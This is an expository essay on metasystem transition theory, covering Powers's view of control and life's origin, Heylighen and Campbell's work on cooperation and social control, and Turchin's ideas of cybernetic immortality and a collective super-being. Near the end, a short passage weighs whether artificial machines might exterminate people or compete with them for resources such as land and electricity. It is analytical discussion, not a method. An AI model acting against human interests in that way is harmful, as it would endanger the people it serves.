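Powers said he meant Joslyn's active control, and he added a condition about energy. A control system in his sense needs a sensor that measures some variable, a reference value at which to hold it, a comparator that finds the difference between the two, and an effector that acts to reduce that difference. It must also *amplify*, using its own energy supply to turn a small difference into a large action. A furnace that warms a room cooled by a draught gets its energy from its own fuel, not from the draught. A ball pushed up the side of a bowl also returns to where it was, but all the energy for its return comes from the push. By this standard, springs and crystals do not control anything.

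A simple calculation shows what amplification does. Let d be the change that a disturbance would cause if nothing opposed it, e the change that remains, and G the amplification. The system's action is −Ge, so e = d − Ge, and

e = d/(1 + G)

If G is 99, a draught that would have cooled the room by 10 degrees cools it by only 0.1. A very stiff spring also hardly moves when something pushes it, so a small error is not enough to show control. Powers distinguishes a control system from a spring by the source of the energy.

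He proposed that control and life began as the same event. In his scenario, many kinds of molecules form and break up in a shared chemical mixture. Their fragments alter the mixture, which affects how accurately the same kinds of molecules form again. If a molecule's fragments increase a chance change in the mixture, that kind of molecule soon alters or disappears. If they oppose the change, the conditions that favour that kind of molecule last longer, and so does the molecule. Natural selection would therefore favour negative feedback from the start.

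This protection is weak without amplification. Powers supposed that some of the reactions came to depend on catalysts, which speed up a reaction without being consumed. A small disturbance could then produce a large chemical response, and replication would become much more accurate. But every control system has a limit beyond which copying goes wrong. Most of the new variants control their surroundings less well and die out, while a few may do better. Powers expected long stable periods separated by short bursts of change, a pattern some biologists see in the later evolutionary record.

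The next stage adds a bias to the loop, so that the molecules hold the mixture at a level it would not settle at by itself. That level is a reference value, and Powers thought a purpose was nothing more than this. The purpose of these molecules is to keep the mixture in a certain state, and accurate reproduction is a consequence. He preferred to use the term "metasystem transition" only when one molecule acts by setting another's reference value.

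Powers then skipped what may have been many further levels and turned to *reorganisation*, in which an organism senses that something vital is going wrong and changes itself at random until things improve. His example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims in a straight line and then tumbles into a random new direction. It tumbles sooner when conditions are getting worse and later when they are getting better. This moves it towards food more than half as fast as it could travel by steering, and gives it much of the benefit of trial and error without dying from its errors.

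Powers called the essay speculative and the story "based more on imagination than fact". The bacterium is good evidence that reorganisation can work, but it has little bearing on the first molecules. His chemical evidence is Hayashi and Sakamoto's 1986 computer model of an enzyme. The product of a reaction tends to switch off the enzyme that helps to make it, and another substance tends to switch the enzyme on. In the simulation, the product settled at a level set by the other substance, and varying the supply of raw material over a tenfold range did not change that level. Chemical reactions can therefore hold a quantity steady, as a thermostat does. But cells make enzymes, as Powers pointed out, so the earliest molecules could not have used them.

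It also isn't clear why natural selection would favour molecules that stabilise a shared mixture at the beginning of the scenario, since neighbours that contribute nothing benefit too. Something has to keep the benefit close to the molecules that produce it. A membrane would do this, and Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Origins of Life* lists one among the components a first organism needs.

### Codes and levels

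The project's account of life's origin places the beginning of control later than Powers did. It begins with large molecules such as DNA, because these are the first to have the coding relations that Joslyn required. Powers's early mixture has no code because ordinary chemistry determines the direction of the feedback.

The enzyme model suggests how the two accounts might fit together. Powers noticed that the substance that sets the level has no direct chemical relation to the product, so it works like the dial on a thermostat. The biologist Jacques Monod had called this independence "gratuity" in 1970 and argued that it let evolution connect almost any signal to almost any reaction. Gratuity is very close to the freedom that Joslyn's semantic relations require. Simple feedback could have come first, and codes could have developed as such molecules evolved.

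Umerez and Moreno also placed the first transition at the beginning of life, in *Origin of life as the first MST: Control Hierarchies and Interlevel Relation* (1995). Joslyn grouped them with Howard Pattee, a physicist who worked on theoretical biology. He described these researchers as treating the origin of life as a problem about systems and coming to see meaning as essential to it.

Pattee had asked in the title of a 1969 paper how a molecule becomes a message. He distinguished hierarchies of structure from hierarchies of control. A crystal restricts all its atoms in much the same way, so a physicist can describe it by averaging over them. A cell switches on one particular gene and leaves the next one off, and an average would lose that difference. On this view a relation between levels is control only if the upper level acts selectively on the parts below, so Turchin's crystal would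 not count.

### A spring, a thermostat and a cell

A real cell is a good test of these concepts, alongside the spring and the thermostat. *E. coli* makes tryptophan, a building block of proteins. When tryptophan is plentiful, it attaches to a repressor, a protein that then blocks the genes for making more.

| | Turchin's control | Joslyn's passive control | Joslyn's active control | Powers's control |
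|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped spring | Yes, though it has no separate representation | Yes | No, its resting point shifts when conditions change | No, the push supplies the energy |
| Thermostat and furnace | Yes, with a goal | Yes | Yes, by a rule that an engineer chose | Yes, using fuel |
| Cell making tryptophan | Yes, with the repressor as representation | Yes | Yes, by a rule that natural selection chose | Yes, using the cell's own energy |

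Joslyn's active control and Powers's control give the same answers here for different reasons. None of the four concepts distinguishes the thermostat from the cell. The two differ in where their regulators come from, since the cell makes its own repressor and the thermostat is made in a factory. Joslyn therefore had to include the thermostat's maker when he connected control with life.

### Later use

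Moreno later addressed the cell's side of this difference in *Biological regulation* (2015), written with Bich, Mossio and colleagues. The paper describes regulation as an organism "controlling the system from within", and reserves the word for cases in which a dedicated subsystem changes how the rest of the organism works. It distinguishes this from the stability that a network of reactions may have without such a subsystem. This definition is stricter than Powers's account of early chemistry, in which the molecules are their own regulator.

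Umerez (2016), in *Biological Organization from a Hierarchical Perspective*, returns to the relation between levels. He begins with the sequence in biology textbooks that runs from the cell through the organism and the population to the biosphere. This sequence ranks the levels but doesn't show that higher levels control lower ones. Pattee's approach also remains in use. *Control Hierarchies* (2021) presents his view of control as a constraint that changes over time, like a valve rather than a pipe. These works continue the subject of the 1995 paper, but that isn't evidence that the paper had much influence on them.

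Powers's essay has circulated mainly within perceptual control theory, his theory that organisms act to keep what they perceive close to internal reference values. The theory's international association put it on its website in April 2022, among its papers on biology and neuroscience. The association describes the essay as a proposal, and it remains one. Powers suggested testing the principles by simulation, and a good simulation would test whether feedback can spread through a shared mixture that also contains molecules that contribute nothing.

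Joslyn's *Levels of Control and Closure in Complex Semiotic Systems* (2000) makes the most direct use of his own earlier paper, citing it for his definition of a system. It recasts control as *semiotic closure*, a circle in which a system perceives its environment, interprets what it perceives, decides and acts. A model that measures the environment without acting on it leaves the circle open. Joslyn hypothesized that the simplest closures of this kind are equivalent to simple control systems, and these to simple organisms. Taken literally, this would make a thermostat a simple organism, a conclusion he had called "foolish" in 1995. On how new levels form, he referred readers to Turchin, Powers and the engineer James Albus, who had designed layered control systems for robots.

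## Whether human society is a metasystem, and what might follow

The disagreement about control matters most for human society, because the volume's forecasts depend on whether a society controls its members. In *A Dialogue on Metasystem Transition*, the online version of his paper for the volume, Turchin (1999) described society as a "super-being" in which culture controls thinking. Heylighen's own paper treated people who join into a society as forming only a supersystem, which lacks the constrained variation of a metasystem. Powers found no control system above the individual. *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (Heylighen and Campbell, 1995) took a position between Turchin's and Powers's.

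### Culture as a controller

Turchin saw the body of the super-being as all people and everything they have made, including clothes, machines and books. Language connects their brains. A man who sees three enemies enter a cave and two come out knows at once that one is still inside. If twenty go in and nineteen come out, he needs pebbles or number words to keep track. The pebbles are a model of the enemies that exists outside his head, so other people can use it and improve it. Turchin regarded science as a huge shared model of this kind.

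According to Turchin, Heylighen objected that social integration restricts only the exchange of thoughts, not the development of new ways of thinking. Heylighen nonetheless put social interaction on his list of important transitions. Turchin replied that society turns individuals' thoughts into systems of thinking and implants these in the next generation. He added that an isolated person could not create our culture in a million years. But this argument shows only that people depend on society, not that society controls them. Teaching is a better answer to Heylighen, since a child who learns to ask for proofs will develop different ideas from one who doesn't. But Turchin couldn't separate the part of culture that controls thinking from the rest. He suggested that even learning to lace boots controls a person's thinking to some degree, at least about boots.

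Powers held that a control system must have a goal and a perception to compare with it. Heylighen and Campbell report that he accepted that social systems exist and that people influence one another, but thought no collective system had goals or perceptions of its own. He told them that two blacksmiths controlling the same hammer could strike twice as hard, but would probably hit the anvil more often than the horseshoe.

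A legal system is a hard case for both sides. The law sets a standard, the police look for departures from it, and the courts order corrections. Turchin could call this control by society. Powers could answer that each officer and judge acts on his or her own perceptions, and that nobody else is perceiving anything. Their disagreement would not be about the events but about whether a goal has to belong to a single perceiver.

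Heylighen and Campbell set this question aside. They defined social control as any constraint that makes individuals act more for the benefit of their social system than they otherwise would. Oddly, this means that a dictator who directs a whole population to its ruin exerts no social control. But the definition suited their purpose of finding out whether evolution makes societies more integrated.

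### Why cooperation breaks down

Turchin's formula for a metasystem starts with the controller already in place. Heylighen and Campbell started with independent individuals and asked what happens to one when another becomes fitter, meaning more likely to survive and reproduce. They distinguished five cases. In this table A always gains 1. The numbers are only illustrative; the original uses inequalities.

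| Type | Change in B | Total change | How much A gains on B | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-competitive | −1.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | Trees growing taller to reach the light |
| Competitive | −1 | 0 | 2 | Two animals dividing a fixed amount of food |
| Partially competitive | −0.5 | +0.5 | 1.5 | Two species that share some foods but not others |
| Independent | 0 | +1 | 1 | Two species with no resources in common |
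| Synergetic | +0.5 | +1.5 | 0.5 | The alga and fungus that form a lichen |

A tree that grows taller takes light from its neighbours, so they have to grow too. In the end they all get about as much light as before, but they have had to produce more wood and are more likely to blow over. If one tree stopped growing alone, the others would shade it. The table shows why natural selection doesn't prevent this. Selection favours whichever competitor is ahead, and A gains most on B in the super-competitive case, even though the two together lose.

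If B gained 1.5, A would fall behind B even though both had gained. Heylighen and Campbell compared this to "strong altruism". Heylighen's earlier *Evolution, Selfishness and Cooperation* (1992) reserves that term for helping others to one's own detriment, so by its definitions this would be weak altruism.

Similar individuals need the same things, so they are likely to compete. This makes a society harder to form than a nervous system, whose parts already belong to one organism. Wolves hunting together can kill a deer that none of them could kill alone, especially if one goes for the throat while another holds a leg. But each wolf can also gain by stealing another's kill.

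Cooperation also attracts free riders, who share the benefits without contributing. Suppose ten people can each pay 1 into a fund that triples the money and divides it equally among all ten. If everyone pays, each ends up 2 ahead. If one person refuses, she ends up 2.7 ahead and the others only 1.7. If everyone refuses, nobody gains anything. Each person is 0.7 better off by refusing, whatever the others do.

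Heylighen and Campbell added that evolution works faster on individuals than on groups because individuals have fewer possibilities to try. If each of ten members can behave in four ways, the group has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible combinations. The fund shows that cooperation can fail even without this difference in speed.

### Shared control

Their solution was *shared control*, a constraint that keeps the controls of all members of a group alike. Whatever benefits one member's control then benefits the group's, so a free rider's control gains nothing at the others' expense. Requiring all ten members to follow the same rule would also cut the possibilities to try from a million to four. A shared rule can still assign members different jobs.

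In an ant colony the shared control is genetic. The workers are closely related and only the queen reproduces, so a worker spreads the genes they share by helping the colony. But the workers aren't genetically identical, and each would benefit from having her own offspring while keeping her sisters sterile. Heylighen and Campbell describe how workers pass the queen's fertility-suppressing chemicals to their sisters and eat eggs that other workers lay. When honeybees lose their queen, formerly sterile workers start competing to reproduce. Enforcement therefore seems to matter at least as much as genetic similarity.

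The cells of a body are usually much more alike genetically than the ants in a colony, yet specialisation among them is rare. The biologist Leo Buss counted 23 groups of protists, which are mostly single-celled organisms. Of these, 17 have multicellular members, but only three (the plants, fungi and animals) developed specialised cells in more than a handful of species. Heylighen and Campbell used these figures to illustrate how competition between cells obstructs a division of labour. The figures are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it, and Buss wrote that almost nothing was known about why so few groups had developed specialised cells.

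People reproduce separately, so their genes can diverge. Heylighen and Campbell thought that culture could provide the shared control instead. They relied on Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's model of *conformist transmission*, in which learners tend to adopt the majority's belief. A simplified version shows how quickly this can work. Suppose 60% of a group hold a belief, and each member of the next generation asks three people at random and follows the majority. The chance of adopting the belief is

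0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

About 90% hold the belief after four generations, and more than 99% do after six. In a neighbouring group that starts at 40%, the belief almost disappears. Small differences between groups have become large ones, and groups whose beliefs favour cooperation can then replace the others.

Conformity spreads harmful beliefs as easily as useful ones, so the argument depends on competition between groups to remove the harmful ones. That competition produces what Heylighen and Campbell called "clique selfishness", in which members help each other and act against outsiders. A shared belief is also not enough to stop cheating. Everyone in a town can believe that people should pay taxes while some still don't pay.

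### Four ways of restraining people

Heylighen and Campbell thought a complex society needs at least four mechanisms to keep selfishness in check:

- *Mutual monitoring* means that people watch one another and punish cheats, often by shunning them. It works well in small groups, but in large ones many members never meet. Small groups can also turn it against the organisation they belong to. Factory workers know who is doing careless work, but loyalty leads them to cover it up.
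- *Internalised restraint* works even when nobody is watching, because people believe that a rule is right or that an afterlife will reward them for obeying it. On this account, the extravagant royal tombs of early states made the afterlife more credible by showing that the rulers believed in it. The restraint weakens as beliefs diverge, which they tend to do in large populations.
- *Law* gives people with different beliefs the same written rules. It is the mechanism most like a conventional control system, with an authority above the people it controls. But a state can't put a police officer next to every citizen, and no wording covers every situation, so lawyers find loopholes. Orders and reports also become distorted as they pass through a bureaucracy.
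- *Markets* need no central authority and adapt quickly. A seller who asks too much loses customers. But the feedback can turn positive, as when people buy something because they expect its price to rise. Traders can also gain by cheating, so markets depend on the other three mechanisms.

Markets don't meet Powers's standard for control because they have no fixed reference value and their corrections are usually smaller than the disturbances. The four mechanisms can also conflict, with religion, law, prices and friends each favouring a different action. For this reason Heylighen and Campbell found it hard to see an integrated metasystem in society, though they thought all four mechanisms worked at the metasystem level.

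Heylighen and Campbell also considered why groups put up with leaders. In laboratory experiments, groups of five people each held a few playing cards and had to pick out the best poker hand together. The groups did best when all messages went through one person, even if that person was the least able of the five. Groups whose members could all talk to each other gradually adopted the same arrangement. Heylighen and Campbell suggested that a coordinator is so useful that a group can still benefit when the coordinator takes an unfair share. Their example was American chief executives, whose pay was reputedly about 200 times that of their lowest-paid workers. They didn't claim that the card task was representative. It leaves out the free-rider problem, since all five players wanted the same result.

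Their argument implies that a world society would be particularly difficult to achieve. Competition between groups favours cooperation within them, and firms, cities and nations all have rivals, but the whole world has none. Heylighen and Campbell therefore doubted what they took to be Turchin's prediction, that nations would inevitably form a world government. In the dialogue, however, Turchin expected only part of humanity to integrate and called further evolution possible but not necessary. Heylighen and Campbell still wanted people to design a world government, and thought the World Wide Web might help spread cooperative beliefs.

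### Immortality and "human plankton"

Turchin expected that nervous systems would one day exchange information directly, and that a new level of control would form over the connected brains, perhaps with its own consciousness. This forecast was also part of his ethics. He thought the supreme good was further evolution, led by science, and that this required both the integration of people and their creative freedom. He accepted that people can't learn what to want from knowledge of evolution, only how they might achieve immortality if they wanted it.

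He used the term *cybernetic immortality* for the idea that a person's organisation could survive a partial, or perhaps even complete, change of the material that carries it. People would grow up much as they do now and connect to the larger system when ageing became a problem. Joslyn, Turchin and Heylighen (1993) hoped this prospect could replace religious immortality as a source of ultimate values. Principia Cybernetica leaves open whether the result would be many immortal individuals or a single collective being.

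Turchin held that a thing remains the same thing if it changes only a little at a time. This supports his suggestion of replacing a brain gradually, but it gives less support to his suggestion that future scientists might continue the life of someone whose brain had been frozen. It also doesn't settle which of two identical copies would be the original person.

Another argument was evolutionary. Principia Cybernetica's *The Future of Humanity* predicts a transition after which evolution will work on memes rather than genes. Joslyn and Turchin (1993) argued that death, which biological evolution needs, would then serve no purpose and would destroy a source of new ideas. But memes can outlive the people who thought of them, as Aristotle's ideas have for more than two thousand years. The sceptic in the dialogue also worries about a world full of old people who can't give up the ideas of their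 youth. Turchin answers that births would continue and that immortal minds would keep changing.

Since integration had to be voluntary, Turchin thought many people would decline it. He and Joslyn had called such people "human plankton" in *The Cybernetic Manifesto* (1990). He compared them to the simple organisms that still make up most of the living world, and expected the integrated groups to "seize the top level of control".

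The sceptic says the manifesto reminds him of Stalinism, with the masses carrying out plans from above. The comparison was easy to draw from the manifesto's language, which in Principia Cybernetica's copy describes God as "the highest level of control in the Universe". An American military reviewer had already accused Turchin of seeking a new totalitarian order in his book *The Inertia of Fear*. Turchin called the accusation absurd. He had been active in the Soviet human rights movement, the book was mainly an attack on Soviet totalitarianism, and the KGB had confiscated half of the manuscript.

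He replied that control limits freedom but need not involve compulsion. A mother, for example, controls her child's behaviour when she kisses him. He argued that democracies have at least as many hierarchies as dictatorships, but that these overlap, so a colonel can command a regiment and still take orders from his wife. He also pointed out that cells continue to feed and divide inside a body. Similarly, an integrated society would have to preserve each person's creative freedom.

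This is a good answer to the charge that Turchin wanted a tyranny, but it doesn't protect the people who stay out. When the sceptic foresees a race of masters and a race of slaves, Turchin answers that those who decline to join must accept the consequences. They might still be controlled by those who do join. The comparison with cells isn't very comforting either, since most cells in an animal's body leave no descendants in the next generation.

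### Personas and artificial creatures

Moritz also wrote about cybernetic immortality in the volume. He recently returned to the subject, recalling the "George Washington Persona" he proposed in 1995, a predictive model built from everything a person wrote. He calls it an exact description of today's generative agents and argues that people have now achieved the mechanics of cybernetic immortality. He regrets that algorithms have replaced people in selecting ideas.

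Such a persona achieves much less than Turchin wanted, which was to preserve self-consciousness and personal history. It could predict what Washington would write without being conscious, and it would contain nothing about his life that the texts leave out. *Generative Ghosts* (2024) sets out a research agenda on the benefits and risks of AI agents that represent the dead. Nairn and Bhargava, in *The Datafication of the Soul*, describe the afterlife as increasingly a technological and commercial question. Interest in Moritz's subject has clearly grown, but that doesn't show that his paper caused the growth.

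The sceptic also asks whether artificial creatures might eventually eliminate human beings. Turchin thought it "extremely unlikely" that people would create independent machines that exterminated them. He argued that evolution builds on what it has already produced, while such machines would have to start from scratch. He expected combinations of human and machine instead, and thought bacteria or viruses were more likely to cause human extinction.

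The premise is wrong for current AI, which learns from a huge amount of human writing. *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), a talk by a statistician, describes generative AI as the retrieval and synthesis of information. The premise also fits badly with Turchin's own view of science as a model of the world that can be separated from human minds and run on machines. A machine that has this model doesn't need to repeat billions of years of evolution.

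Without the premise, Turchin's argument no longer supports the claim that extermination is unlikely, but that doesn't mean extermination is likely. Learning from people doesn't guarantee that a machine will need them or share their aims. By Heylighen and Campbell's reasoning, much would depend on whether people and machines competed for the same resources, such as land and electricity.

### Later theories of human society

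According to Principia Cybernetica's summary, François treated a metasystem transition in human society as already under way. Cadell Last's *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory* takes up the same subject in much more detail. It cites Heylighen and Campbell for the idea that a metasystem forms when controls coordinate systems that were previously separate. In each of Last's transitions, a new way of handling information helps people to exploit a new source of energy:

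| Organisation | Energy | Information | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bands and tribes | Hunted and cooked meat | Spoken language | Usually 100–250 people |
| Chiefdoms and kingdoms | Farming | Writing | From 1,000 people to empires of 10–100 million |
| Nation-states | Fossil fuels | Printing | Up to 1–1.5 billion people |
| Possible global system | Mainly solar power | The internet | 8–12 billion people |

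Last argues that the new medium always comes before the new energy source is stable. The claim depends on the word "stable", because people in Mesopotamia farmed for thousands of years before anyone there wrote. East Asian printers had movable type by 1041, but the industrial transition began in England, so the medium is not sufficient. Three past cases are also a small basis for predicting a fourth. Last admits to having more questions than answers about who or what would control a global system, and doesn't solve the problem that the world has no rivals.

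The *Information-Energy Metasystem Model*, a conference abstract that uses the same three historical stages, argues that human control systems have failed to align with global goals such as equality and environmental stability, though Powers would have asked whose goals these are.

Campbell died in May 1996, the year after the volume appeared. *Variations in Variation and Selection* (Bickhard and Campbell, 2003), which Bickhard completed, extended Campbell's ideas about selection to physical systems such as growing crystals. Heylighen continued to work on society. In 1995 he and Campbell had rejected Turchin's view of society as a super-organism because it ignored the competition between members. Heylighen's later papers, several of which Last cites, include *The Global Superorganism* and work on a "global brain", an intelligent network formed by people and computers. In their joint paper,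 he and Campbell had mentioned the Web only as a possible route to worldwide cooperation, and had cautioned that people prefer to communicate with those who already share their beliefs.
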